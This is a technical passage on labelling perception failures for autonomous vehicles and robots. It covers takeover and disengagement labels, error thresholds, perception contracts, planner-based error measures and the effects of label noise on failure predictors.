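The last column depends on what "safety gain" means, and the paper gives no formula for it. The gain must compare the failures that remain, because if it measured the increase in avoided failures, the last entry for 40% manual driving would mean that the predictor avoids 180% of all failures. Handing over at regular intervals for 25% of the time leaves about 75% of the failures, so with a gain of 153.7% the predictor leaves 75/2.537, or about 30%.

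Hecker and colleagues suggest that the strictest setting did worst because its labels are too sensitive to small irregularities in the recorded steering and speed. The share of moments that count as failures may also matter. If it is 60%, handing over 25% of the time can avoid at most 42% of failures, however good the predictor is. The two-second window raises this share because it covers nine moments. If each had an independent 10% chance of being a failure, 61% of windows would contain at least one, though real errors cluster, which lowers the figure.

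A fixed threshold in degrees is also a poor measure of danger, because a steering error of a given size gets the same label at any speed. In a typical car, turning the steering wheel by 5° turns the front wheels by about a third of a degree. Held for two seconds, that moves the car sideways by 3 cm at 10 km/h, 83 cm at 50 km/h and 3.3 m at 100 km/h.

A deeper problem is that the human's choice is only one of several acceptable ones. If the driver turns left at an intersection and the model goes straight, the label is "failure", although both may be safe. The driving model failed most often at intersections, and Hecker and colleagues attribute much of this to the model not knowing the driver's route. A predictor can therefore do well on these labels by recognising intersections. Giving the driving model the route would fix these cases, but not the many other disagreements between good drivers,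 such as whether to overtake a cyclist before a bend.

Agreement with the human is weak evidence too. The driving model receives the human's recent speeds and steering angles as input, and at four samples a second it can get most moments right by repeating the last values. Repeating the last speed would exceed the 2 km/h threshold only when the human braked or accelerated at more than 2.2 m/s². A model that has failed to detect a stopped lorry ahead can therefore match the human until the human brakes. The failure labels then mark when the human reacted, which may be well after the lorry first became visible.

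### Takeovers and collisions

Test cars produce outcome labels whenever automated driving ends unexpectedly, which engineers call a disengagement. An automatic safety measure or a human can trigger one, according to *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion*. Christopher Kuhn's research group in Munich trained predictors on these events using recordings from BMW's test cars. *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* describes a predictor trained on three months of driving, with sensor data from up to ten seconds before each disengagement. The group collected more than 2,600 disengagements over more than six months for *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, which used the car's planned paths as input.

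Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, compares the inputs.

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Car's own motion, such as speed and steering angle | 78.8% |
| Planned paths | 79.6% |
| Camera images | 85.1% |
| All three | 89.1% |

The combined predictor caught over 86% of the failures seven seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate just under 15%. On the road, that rate would mean about 54 false alarms for each takeover if a car had one takeover an hour and the predictor judged every ten-second stretch. Seven seconds is also short notice for inattentive drivers, who needed up to 40 seconds to regain full control in a simulator study Kuhn cites.

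Kuhn defines these failures as states in which the car can't drive safely, whichever component is at fault. This definition suits a warning to the driver, who has to take over in any case, but not a perception failure predictor. To predict the errors of an image segmentation network, Kuhn switched to labeling the network's errors at each pixel.

In the first row of the table, a predictor that received only the car's motion, with no view of the road, was right 78.8% of the time, which is a reason for caution about the other rows. Advani and colleagues conclude from results like this that the car's motion is a necessary baseline for predictors that read a planner's internal activations. The same baseline makes sense for a camera-based predictor trained on takeovers, which may have learned to recognise tight bends and motorway exits, where drivers often take over, without learning anything about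 perception errors.

*LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) used takeovers to teach a small wheeled robot to navigate. A person followed the robot along pavements and took over when it hit something, drove into the street or turned into a driveway, or was about to do so. The robot needed 1,926 takeovers in 17.4 km, about one every 9 m. The team trained a network to predict whether a takeover would follow, given the camera image and a planned series of steering commands. The robot then chose the commands with the lowest predicted risk.

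On 2.3 km of new pavement, the robot drove an average of 87.5 m between takeovers, compared with 13.4 m for a robot that imitated the recorded driving. Further training on another 1.3 km stretch raised the average there from 101 m to 218 m. This improvement is based on about 13 takeovers before the further training and 6 after, and the robot was retested on pavement it had already seen.

Kahn and colleagues did not need to find out why the robot failed, because a robot that avoids takeovers does its job whatever their cause. They also gave the network the steering commands, which affect the label. If a robot faces a parked bicycle, steering left may be safe while going straight leads to a takeover. A failure predictor trained only on images would get both labels for the same scene, and would learn how often the robot happened to steer badly there.

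### Too few failures to learn from

A robot that needs help every 9 m supplies plenty of failure labels, but they become scarce once a robot is reliable enough to use. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) estimated that OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, fails once in 1,250 miles (about 2,000 km) of simulated motorway traffic. At that rate, collecting 1,000 failures would take about two million kilometres of driving.

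Because of this scarcity, *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* splits the task in two instead of learning it end to end. A network that predicted the probability of a navigation failure directly from raw images would memorise the places where the few failures in its training data happened.

1. Train a predictor of depth errors on image patches, using a depth camera as the reference. Every drive yields many such labels.
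2. Keep only the patches that this predictor flags as likely errors, and label them by whether a navigation failure followed within a fixed time. Train a second predictor on these labels.

The second predictor has much less to learn, because the first has already discarded most of the image. In a new simulated town, the two-step method predicted more than 70% of catastrophic failures, such as collisions, and more than 70% of failures that a person could fix, such as the robot getting stuck behind a phantom obstacle. An end-to-end network did about as well in the training town but much worse in the new one. This is evidence for splitting the task, but the two-step method also learned from the depth camera's labels, so the extra data may explain part of the difference.

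The researchers used the predictions to choose a real robot's routes through a building. The robot completed all 20 tasks, compared with 16 for a planner that only remembered where earlier failures had happened. The trial was small, but the result shows the advantage of recognising a risky surface by its appearance, since the other planner had to fail at a place before avoiding it.

Simulation can also produce failures faster than driving does. Norden and colleagues start with ordinary simulated traffic, discard the safest runs, create variations of the more dangerous ones, and repeat until only failures are left. This took about a hundredth of the simulations that random sampling would have needed. But a failure predictor trained on the results would learn from simulated images and from the assumptions the simulator's designers made about traffic.

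### What takeovers leave out

Suppose a fleet of test cars makes 1,000 perception errors in a month, and 20 of them lead to takeovers. The safety drivers take over 60 times in all, and the other 40 takeovers have different causes, such as a badly planned lane change or a nervous driver.

| | Takeover | No takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Perception error | 20 | 980 |
| No perception error | 40 | 98,960 |

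The table divides the month into 100,000 ten-second stretches. Each error and each takeover has its own stretch, except that a takeover caused by an error shares that error's stretch. As labels for perception failures, the takeovers have a recall of 2% (20 of 1,000), so the missed-failure rate is 98%. Their precision is 33% (20 of 60). Two-thirds of the failure labels are therefore wrong, but the false-failure rate is only 0.04% because stretches without an error are so common.

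Many of the 980 errors that didn't lead to a takeover were harmless only by luck. If the detector misses a pedestrian who happens to wait at the kerb, nobody takes over, and the error gets the same label as a small mistake in the position of a distant tree. Suppose that 80 of the 980 were near misses like this. Takeovers would then identify 20 of 100 dangerous errors, which is better than the 2% recall for all errors but still leaves out most of what the predictor should learn. The near misses may also look just like the errors that led to takeovers, in which case the predictor is trained on similar images with opposite labels.

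Training on the 40 other takeovers makes the predictor report perception errors where the planner was at fault. If the planner merges too late at motorway junctions, images of junctions will carry many failure labels even when the detector has found every vehicle. Improving the detector will not reduce the takeovers there.

A takeover also leaves no record of what would have happened without it. A driver who brakes for a cyclist can't know whether the car was about to brake by itself, and a cautious driver will create failure labels where a more relaxed one would have waited. When a training sequence ran past a takeover, Kahn and colleagues filled the rest with random steering commands and labelled every further step as a takeover, assuming that no command would have helped. That is a sensible precaution for a robot learning to keep away from the kerb, but some of the labels may be wrong,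 because a robot half a metre from the kerb may still have had room to turn.

Even when a perception error did cause the takeover, the label comes after the error. Kuhn notes that a car has probably been driving unsafely for some time before a collision. Suppose a detector loses a cyclist from 5 seconds to 3.5 seconds before the takeover. The planner speeds up, and the driver needs a moment to notice. At ten frames a second, labelling the ten seconds before the takeover as failures marks 100 frames, of which 15 contain the error. Labelling only the last three seconds marks 30 frames, none of which contains the error. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* reduces this problem by labelling only patches that its first predictor has flagged, although a flagged patch can still fall within the window by coincidence.

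### Assigning a failure to perception or planning

Before using takeovers to train a perception failure predictor, developers have to sort them by cause. *DRARL* (2025) automates part of the sorting by looking for road users who behaved unexpectedly. For each road user, a model generates 1,000 possible future states, and the method treats the actual state as abnormal if its probability is below 0.01%. In one example, a pedestrian who seemed likely to give way suddenly sped up. The method correctly identified 2,221 of 2,400 frames from "casual" disengagements and 568 of 600 frames from disengagements that the driving policy had not caused.

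This kind of sorting depends on correct records of where the road users were. If the records come from the car's own perception system, an error can look like strange behaviour. If a detector places a pedestrian 2 m too far back and corrects the position half a second later, the pedestrian will appear to have suddenly sprinted.

Ma and colleagues give a vision-language model the images and the planned path and ask it whether the foreground, the background or the weather caused the collision. They report that its answers matched the experts' in about 92% of cases, but they had only 27 annotated failures and derived the three categories from the same 27. The categories also don't separate perception from planning. "Weather" is a correct answer both when rain hides a pedestrian from the detector, which is a perception failure, and when rain lengthens the braking distance beyond what the planner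 allowed for, which is not.

Developers can test whether a perception error changed the outcome by replaying the event in simulation. They run the planner twice from the same starting point, once with the recorded perception output and once with the reference in its place.

| With recorded perception | With the reference | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | No collision | Perception error |
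| Collision | Collision | Planner, another road user, or an unavoidable situation |
| No collision | No collision | Takeover was a precaution, or the replay missed something |
| No collision | Collision | Planner, with a perception error that happened to help |

The replay first has to reproduce the original behaviour. OpenPilot's components normally run in real time without waiting for each other, so Norden and colleagues had to build a version that runs in step with the simulator's clock and gives the same result every time. The recording also doesn't show what would have happened if the driver hadn't taken over, so from that point the simulator has to simulate how other road users would have reacted to a car that kept going. A small change in how quickly a simulated driver brakes can determine whether there is a collision.

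Replacing the perception output can change how the car fails. Norden and colleagues warn that this can happen in any test that inserts extra software between components, which is one reason they test the whole system as a black box. A planner tuned to flickering, slightly late detections may brake too sharply when it receives perfect ones. Both runs would then end in a collision, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the perception system was not at fault.

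Some failures have no single cause. Suppose a car follows another at the same speed with a gap of 0.8 seconds, and both can brake equally hard. The detector takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that the car ahead is braking, and the planner and brakes need another 0.5 seconds. The total delay of 0.9 seconds is longer than the gap, so the cars collide. Perfect perception would cut the delay to 0.5 seconds and prevent the collision, which suggests that the detector is at fault. But a planner that kept a gap of 1.5 seconds would also have prevented it, even with the same detection delay. The replay in the table changes only the perception output, so it always attributes the failure to the detector in such cases.

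Replay also needs a reference, and outcome labels were supposed to avoid the work of producing one. For the fleet in the earlier example, the work is manageable because only 60 takeovers need a reference. If every replay gave the right answer, the precision of the labels would rise from 33% to 100%. Recall would stay at 2%, since nobody replays the 980 errors that aren't in the log.

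## How the error threshold changes what is learned

The failure label also depends on the error threshold τ, regardless of whether the reference comes from an annotator, a second sensor or a later frame. Changing τ changes the number of failures and can reverse which scenes the predictor learns to rate as risky.

### Why one predictor can't serve two thresholds

Suppose a depth estimator makes only the errors in this invented table and is exact the rest of the time.

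| Scene | Error | How often | Failure rate at τ = 0.5 m | Failure rate at τ = 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 m | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| B | 3 m | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| C | 0.6 m | 10% | 10% | 0% |

Given enough data, a predictor trained at τ = 0.5 m scores scene A at 0.6 and scenes B and C at 0.1. At τ = 1 m, only B ever fails. Recalibration can't adapt the first predictor's scores to the 1 m threshold, because it replaces each score with a new one by a fixed rule. B and C have the same score, so any rule gives them the same new score. A rule that preserves the order of the scores also keeps A ranked highest, even though A never fails at 1 m.

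The next table gives the AUROC of two predictors, one trained at each threshold, on equal numbers of moments from the three scenes. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor trained at | Tested on labels at 0.5 m | Tested on labels at 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.5 m | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| τ = 1 m | 0.36 | 0.84 |

Each predictor is useful at its own threshold and worse than guessing at the other.

In general, the predictor learns S(τ) = P(d > τ | z), the share of cases with input z whose error d exceeds the threshold τ. This share falls as τ rises, and the ranking of two scenes by failure probability reverses wherever their curves cross. If the errors in one scene are twice as large as in another, the curves never cross and the ranking is the same at every threshold. The curves cross when one scene produces frequent small errors, for example from blur, and another produces rare large ones,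 for example when the software mistakes a reflection for a hole in the floor.

A developer can check whether this happens in real data by filling in the same kind of grid, testing every predictor on the labels from every threshold. Hecker and colleagues used three settings of the steering and speed thresholds but tested each predictor only on labels from its own setting, which fills only the grid's diagonal. Their results therefore don't show whether the riskiest moments stayed the same across settings.

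### Thresholds in use

The minimum IoU in box matching is also an error threshold. If a box has the right size but is shifted sideways by a distance s, its IoU is (w − s)/(w + s), where w is the object's width. Setting this equal to the minimum IoU and solving for s gives the displacement at which an otherwise perfect detection becomes a missed object.

| Rule | Sideways error allowed for a car 1.8 m wide | For a pedestrian 0.5 m wide |
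|---|---|---|
| IoU of at least 0.7 | 0.32 m | 0.09 m |
| IoU of at least 0.5 | 0.60 m | 0.17 m |
| Position within 1 m | 1 m | 1 m |
| Position within 3 m, as in *TRIM* | 3 m | 3 m |

An IoU rule is therefore several times stricter for pedestrians than for cars, although a planner may need to know both positions equally well.

Ramanagopal and colleagues required an IoU of 0.7 when they scored their car detectors on KITTI, but relaxed it to 0.5 when they measured whether adding the flagged cars improved the detections, because tracking a box or shifting it between stereo images can displace it. The gain they found applies only to the 0.5 threshold. At 0.7, a recovered car with an IoU of 0.6 would still count as missed and its box would count as a false detection, so the gain could shrink or become a loss. Their method is better suited to labeling roughly where the detector missed a car than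 to producing labels that depend on exact position.

A cut-off on the accuracy of a whole frame is a second threshold, in addition to the IoU minimum. Suppose a frame contains ten cars, and the detector's boxes have an IoU of 0.6 for five of them and above 0.7 for the rest. At a minimum of 0.5 the detector found every car, and at 0.7 it missed half of them. The frame's label can therefore change when either threshold moves.

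Rabiee and Biswas counted any depth error above 1 m as a failure, regardless of distance. Stereo depth errors grow with the square of the distance, so a fixed threshold produces a much higher failure rate at long range than at short range. The next table shows failure rates for the stereo camera from the section on later frames, assuming normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 m at 60 m.

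| Distance | Standard deviation of the error | Failures at a tolerance of 1 m | Failures at a tolerance of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.07 m | Almost none | Almost none |
| 20 m | 0.28 m | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 40 m | 1.1 m | 37% | 7% |
| 60 m | 2.5 m | 69% | 23% |

With the 1 m tolerance, a predictor can score well just by recognising distant surfaces, which a planner could do from the depth estimate alone. A gross mismatch on a wall 10 m away is more dangerous than an error on a distant surface, but such mismatches would be a tiny share of the failures in the training set. A 5% tolerance reduces this bias towards distant surfaces but does not remove it.

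### Errors close to the threshold

A reference is never exact, and its noise matters most when the true error is close to τ. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m and τ is 0.5 m. If the true error is 0.45 m, the measured error exceeds τ about 31% of the time, and the program wrongly records a failure. It misses a failure equally often when the true error is 0.55 m. When the true error is 0.3 m or 0.7 m, only about 2% of the labels are wrong.

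These mistakes usually raise the base rate across a dataset, because small errors tend to outnumber large ones and more cases lie just below the threshold than just above it. If the true errors follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the base rate by about exp(σ²/2μ²), as long as τ is several times σ. For μ = 0.2 m and σ = 0.1 m, the base rate rises from 8.2% to about 9.3%.

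The composition of the failures changes more than their number. In this example, a quarter of the recorded failures are really correct outputs, and 15% of the true failures get the label "no failure". Reducing the share of false failures requires a more accurate reference. Raising the threshold τ doesn't reduce it, because in an exponential distribution the ratio of cases just below τ to cases just above it is the same for every τ.

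Most of these false failures do little harm to the predictor, because about 95% of them have true errors between 0.3 m and 0.5 m, just below the threshold. Noise n in the measured error has the same effect as varying the threshold randomly from case to case, since d + n > τ is equivalent to d > τ − n. The predictor therefore learns an average of S over thresholds near 0.5 m, which differs slightly from the intended probability. This difference is acceptable if someone chose 0.5 m as a round number, but it matters more if 0.5 m is the exact limit of a safety proof.

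### Thresholds from a perception contract

Engineers can set the error threshold by working out how much error the controller tolerates, rather than picking a round number. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang et al., 2023) describes a contract as a function M that gives a set of permitted outputs M(x) for each true state x.

1. *Conformance.* In every permitted environment, the perception system's output in state x lies inside M(x).
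2. *Correctness.* If the controller receives any outputs from these sets, the whole system still meets its safety requirement.

The real system is safe when both conditions hold. Enlarging M(x) makes one condition easier to meet and the other harder. A very large M(x) contains every output the perception system could produce, but the controller would then have to be safe with almost any input, so nobody could prove correctness.

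In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) calculate the size of these sets from the controller. For a car that uses a camera to keep its lane, they divide the possible states into regions. In each region, they fit a linear function that predicts the typical perception output from the true state. They then use an optimisation program to find the output closest to that prediction that would make the next state violate the requirement. The distance between the two is the largest safe radius, which can serve as τ for that region.

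A simplified version of their car shows how the radius can vary with the state. Let y be the car's true distance from the lane centre and e the error in the camera's estimate of that distance. At each time step, the controller steers the car back by about a tenth of the estimated distance, so the next distance is

y − 0.1(y + e) = 0.9y − 0.1e.

One requirement that Hsieh and colleagues consider is that the car's distance from the centre must never grow. For a car at distance y on the positive side, this holds if the perception error e is between −y and 19y. An error below −y makes the car appear to be on the other side of the centre line, so the controller steers it further out. Errors of up to y in either direction are therefore safe. At 0.8 m off centre, an error of 0.6 m is safe, but a fixed threshold of 0.5 m would label it a failure. At 0.1 m off centre, an error of −0.3 m breaks the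 requirement, but the same threshold would label it "no failure".

The requirement forbids even a harmless drift of a few centimetres, so the radius is zero at the exact centre of the lane, and almost every frame from a well-driven car would count as a failure. Hsieh and colleagues had a related problem in their experiments. The safe sets in some regions matched the camera system's outputs poorly, which they attribute to the strength of the requirement. With finer regions, a narrower range of environments and other requirements, more than 90% of the outputs fell inside the safe sets in some conditions.

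In the simplified model, requiring only that the car stay within 2 m of the centre would permit any error up to 2 m. With the contract, engineers therefore still make a choice, but they choose a requirement for the car's behaviour instead of a threshold for its camera, and that choice is easier to defend to a safety reviewer.

Li and colleagues get the radius from data instead. They run the perception system on tens of thousands of simulated images and fit its typical output for each state. They then use quantile regression to find a radius that contains a chosen share of the outputs, such as 91%. For that share, the regression penalises a radius that is too small about ten times as heavily as one that is too large by the same amount, which leaves 9% of the outputs outside. They then check whether the controller is safe for every output inside the radius. If not, they exclude some lighting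 conditions or divide the starting states more finely, and repeat.

One test of this method used a simulated aircraft that lands by finding points on the runway in camera images. Twelve rounds produced a set of lighting conditions in which 92.4% of the sampled outputs met the contract. All 30 test landings in those conditions stayed within the safe region, while 8 of 10 landings in excluded conditions left it. Some conditions were excluded because of glare from a low sun.

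The drawback of using this radius for failure labels is that it adapts to the perception system, so about 9% of the outputs are failures by construction, even in states where the controller could tolerate far larger errors. The 30 test landings produced about 30,000 outputs, of which 410, or about 14 per landing, fell outside the contract, and none of them led to a violation. When an output falls outside the contract, the proof no longer covers the situation, but the error is not necessarily dangerous. The largest safe radius of Hsieh and colleagues is better suited to failure labels because it depends on the controller.

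A label based on either contract must also measure the error from the centre of M(x), which may differ from the true state. If a landing system always overestimates the aircraft's height by 2 m and the contract allows for that, an output 2 m too high is acceptable, and an output with the correct height could lie outside the contract.

*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) also lets the bound depend on the state. A single bound for all states has to cover the worst state, so the proof must allow for large errors even where the perception system is accurate. The paper uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a bound from errors on held-out data so that it covers a chosen share of new errors. In a standard test problem where an underpowered car must climb out of a valley, the state-dependent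 bounds gave tighter safety guarantees than earlier bounds that varied with time.

Contracts are easier to use for labelling than for monitoring a running robot, because looking up the tolerance M(x) requires the true state x, which isn't available while the robot is driving. After the drive, a program can use the reference's estimate of x both to compute the error and to look up the tolerance.

### Labels looser or stricter than the contract

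Suppose the contract permits errors up to 0.5 m, and the true errors again follow an exponential distribution with mean 0.2 m.

| Label threshold | Base rate | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 36.8% | 78% of the labelled failures are within the contract |
| 0.5 m | 8.2% | Labels match the contract |
| 1 m | 0.7% | 92% of the contract violations get the label "no failure" |

With the looser threshold of 1 m, a low score from the predictor doesn't rule out errors between 0.5 m and 1 m, so the robot can't rely on the safety proof when there is no alarm. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, report a similar problem with a system that has no alarms. Their program uses the camera system's output to estimate the set of states the car might be in, and the cruise controller then acts on the riskiest of them. The program preserved safety in 33 of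 45 simulated scenarios that had been unsafe without it. Miao et al. attribute the other 12 to estimated sets that didn't fully cover the real errors. In the scenarios that worked, the extra caution made runs only 2.8% longer on average.

A stricter label can make the predictor less safe, because a robot can slow down or ask for help only a limited number of times. If the training labels count every error above 0.2 m as a failure, the predictor gives its highest scores to scenes with frequent small errors, like scene A at the start of this section. The robot then uses its alarms on those scenes and may have none left for scenes like B, where errors are rare but large enough to matter.

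### Measuring the effect on the plan

Another way to make the threshold meaningful is to measure error by its effect on the planner. Daftry and colleagues did this by counting the flight paths that perception had judged correctly. In 2020, Philion, Kar and Fidler proposed a more general measure for object detectors. A planning model runs twice, once on the detections and once on the annotated objects, and each run gives a probability distribution over where the car will go. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero if the detector's mistakes don't change the plan.

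With two possible actions, the calculation is short. Let p be the probability of braking when the planner receives the reference, and q the probability when it receives the detections. The divergence is

D = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

| Detector's mistake | p | q | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaces a distant tree | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| Misses a pedestrian on the road | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.15 |
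| Reports a pedestrian who isn't there | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.36 |

The measure separates the tree from the pedestrian without any rule about distances or object classes. But it gives the phantom pedestrian a higher error than the missed one, although needless braking is usually less dangerous than a collision. It measures only how much the plan changes, so a developer has to account separately for how harmful each change is.

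A planner-based measure also reflects the planner's faults. If the planner wouldn't have braked for a pedestrian even if perception had detected them, missing that pedestrian doesn't count as an error. Developers still need to choose a threshold, and a divergence of 0.5 is harder to interpret than an error of 0.5 m. A contract gives a threshold with a clear meaning but requires a controller simple enough to analyse. Planner-based measures suit more complicated planners, as long as developers recompute the labels when the planner changes.

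### Alternatives to a single cut-off

Training the predictor on the size of the error avoids choosing τ before training. It also reduces the effect of small mistakes in the reference. Measuring a 0.45 m error as 0.55 m changes the target by only 0.1 m, but would flip a failure label if τ lay between the two values. However, the developer must choose how to summarise the possible errors as one number. In the opening example, scene A has the larger mean error (0.36 m against 0.30 m), but scene B has the larger root mean squared error (0.95 m against 0.46 m). With quantile regression, A is worse at the 80% quantile and B is worse at the 95% quantile, so choosing the quantile is much the same decision as choosing the threshold.

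A predicted distribution keeps more of the information, but an overly simple one loses it. When Rabiee and Biswas compared their predictor with several copies of the depth network, they treated the error from the copies as normally distributed around zero, with standard deviation σ. The probability of an error above τ is then 1 − erf(τ/(√2 σ)), where erf is the error function. This formula gives a probability for any τ without retraining. But a larger σ gives a larger probability at every τ, so changing τ never changes the ranking of pixels, and the distribution can't represent the difference between scenes A and B.

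*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) describes a model trained to output a set that contains the true state with high probability. A quadcopter using these sets landed safely on a pad, while a baseline without them failed. A controller can plan for every state in such a set, which it can't do with a failure probability alone. The designer still has to choose the probability that the set contains the true state, and the set's size doesn't measure how bad the errors outside it are.

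As a compromise, one network can output the probabilities that the error exceeds each of several thresholds, such as 0.5 m, 1 m and 2 m. It would give scene A the values 0.6, 0 and 0, and scene B the values 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so a planner could distinguish them. The developer should design the network so that the probability can't rise with the threshold, for example by predicting the chance that the error exceeds 1 m among the cases where it exceeds 0.5 m. The scarcity of large errors limits this approach. If errors are exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.2 m, 100,000 cases contain about 8,200 errors above 0.5 m, 670 above 1 m and 5 above 2 m. Real perception systems often make more large errors than that, but the highest threshold will always have the fewest examples.

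Separate labels for overestimates and underestimates are useful when their consequences differ. Rabiee and Biswas distinguish them for depth but use the same threshold in both directions. Developers could instead use a threshold of 1 m for obstacles that seem too far away and 3 m for those that seem too close. In the lane-keeping example, the car tolerates an error 19 times as large in one direction as in the other. Separate thresholds would cover the full range of tolerable errors, whereas a single radius has to use the smaller limit.

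Leaving out cases near the threshold makes the remaining labels more accurate but discards many failures. The next table continues the earlier example with τ = 0.5 m, exponential errors and reference noise of 0.1 m.

| Measured errors left out | Share of all cases lost | Share of recorded failures lost | False failures among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 m | 10% | 39% | 8% |
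| 0.3 to 0.7 m | 22% | 63% | 1% |

Leaving out the cases that fall in the gap also changes the probabilities the predictor learns. With an exact reference, every 0.6 m error in scene A falls in the widest gap, so only A's correct outputs stay in the training set and the predictor learns that A never fails. It is therefore safer to leave out such cases only when the noise is large compared with the gap, or to give them a lower weight instead.

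A binary label is often better than these alternatives, partly because some failures have no measurable size. When a detector misses a pedestrian, for example, it gives no position to compare with the reference, so any number a developer assigns to the miss is arbitrary. Takeovers and collisions are also yes/no events, so a binary predictor can learn from them and from sensor comparisons together.

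Binary labels also limit the effect of large errors in the reference. When a misaligned lidar point lands on a wall 20 m behind a person, the program records one false failure. A network trained on squared error would give that point 400 times the weight of a real 1 m error. And if the robot has only one response, such as slowing down, it needs only the probability that the error is large enough to justify that response. A network trained on binary labels can estimate that probability, as long as τ is set to the error at which slowing down becomes worthwhile.

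## How wrong labels bias the predictor

Every label source described so far produces some wrong labels. Their effect on the failure predictor depends on two rates. The false-failure rate ρ0 is the share of correct outputs labeled "failure", and the missed-failure rate ρ1 is the share of true failures labeled "no failure". If both rates are the same in every scene, the wrong labels distort the predictor's probabilities, but it still ranks scenes correctly. If the rates differ between scenes, a dangerous scene can get the same score as a safe one.

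### Error rates that are the same everywhere

Let η(z) be the probability of a true failure when the sensor input is z. A moment with this input can get the label y = 1 in two ways.

1. Perception fails, with probability η(z), and the label source records it, with probability 1 − ρ1.
2. Perception is correct, with probability 1 − η(z), and the label source wrongly records a failure, with probability ρ0.

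Adding the two gives

P(y = 1 | z) = (1 − ρ1)η(z) + ρ0(1 − η(z)) = ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)η(z).

A predictor trained with cross-entropy on enough data approaches this value instead of η(z). In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues analysed this kind of error, in which the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. They assume that ρ0 + ρ1 < 1. If the sum were one, the predictor would output ρ0 for every scene, and if it were larger, the predictor would rank the scenes in reverse order.

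Suppose the base rate of failure is 2%, the false-failure rate ρ0 is 1% and the missed-failure rate ρ1 is 30%. Among 100,000 moments there are 2,000 true failures, of which 1,400 are labelled as failures. Of the 98,000 correct outputs, 980 are wrongly labelled as failures. The dataset contains 2,380 labelled failures, 2.4% of the total, and 41% of them are false. The share is this high because ρ0, though much lower than ρ1, applies to 49 times as many moments.

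| True failure probability | Learned probability |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 7.9% |
| 50% | 35.5% |
| 100% | 70% |

The predictor ranks the rows correctly, but its outputs for the first two differ by a factor of 1.6 instead of 10. It overestimates risks below about 3% and underestimates higher ones. If the robot raises an alarm at an output of 0.5, it does so only when the true failure probability reaches 71%.

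*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) shows which decisions a developer can get right without knowing ρ0 and ρ1. These include ranking scenes and raising an alarm in every scene that is riskier than average. In the example, the average scene has a true failure probability of 2% and a learned one of 2.4%, and the developer can read the 2.4% off the labels. Keser and Knoll's reweighting gives the average scene a score of 0.5, so a score above 0.5 still means "riskier than average" with these wrong labels. But the developer has to know both rates to raise an alarm at a true probability of 10%.

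Wrong labels also increase the amount of data needed. To distinguish two kinds of scene with failure rates of 2% and 4%, a developer needs about 2.2 times as many moments with the labels in this example as with perfect ones. With the takeovers from the fleet example, where ρ0 was 0.04% and ρ1 was 98%, the factor is about 90. But as long as ρ0 and ρ1 are constant, enough data gives the right ranking.

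### Error rates that depend on the input

Fog can hide objects from the reference as well as from the perception system, so the missed-failure rate may be much higher in fog than in clear air.

| | Fog | Clear air |
|---|---|---|
| True failure probability | 20% | 2% |
| Missed-failure rate ρ1 | 90% | 10% |
| False-failure rate ρ0 | 1% | 1% |
| Moments correctly labelled as failures | 2.0% | 1.8% |
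| Moments wrongly labelled as failures | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Learned probability | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Perception fails ten times as often in fog as in clear air, but the predictor gives both conditions the same score. If ρ1 in fog were 95%, the predictor would learn a failure probability of 1.8% there and rate fog as safer than clear air.

More data of the same kind does not help. Ten thousand moments in each condition contain about 280 failure labels in fog and 278 in clear air, and ten million contain about 280,000 and 278,000. A perception system that truly failed 2.8% of the time in both conditions would produce the same dataset with perfect labels. The recordings contain only inputs and labels, so no training method can use them to distinguish that system from the one with wrong labels.

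Im and Grigas (2023) prove in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that, in the worst case, the error of any method trained only on noisy labels stays above a limit proportional to the average noise rate. They conclude that learning needs either some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data. *Label Noise* (2024) shows that training as if all labels were correct is nearly the best possible strategy in the worst case. The two results are compatible because even the best possible strategy can have a high error.

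Results of this type concern whether a predictor picks the more likely label, which is a weak requirement when failures are rare. "No failure" is the more likely label in both fog and clear air, so a predictor that never raised an alarm would meet this requirement.

The alarm limit matters too, as Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, show for a simpler case. Suppose ρ0 and ρ1 are equal at each input, with a common value f(z) below one half that varies between inputs. The true failure probability then exceeds a limit t exactly when the learned probability exceeds

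t + f(z)(1 − 2t).

At t = 50% the second term is zero, so wrong labels do not change the decision. But robots usually need limits well below 50%, because missing a failure is worse than slowing down needlessly. At t = 10%, the matching limit for the learned probability is 18% where f is 10% and 34% where f is 30%, so no single alarm limit on the learned probability would be right everywhere.

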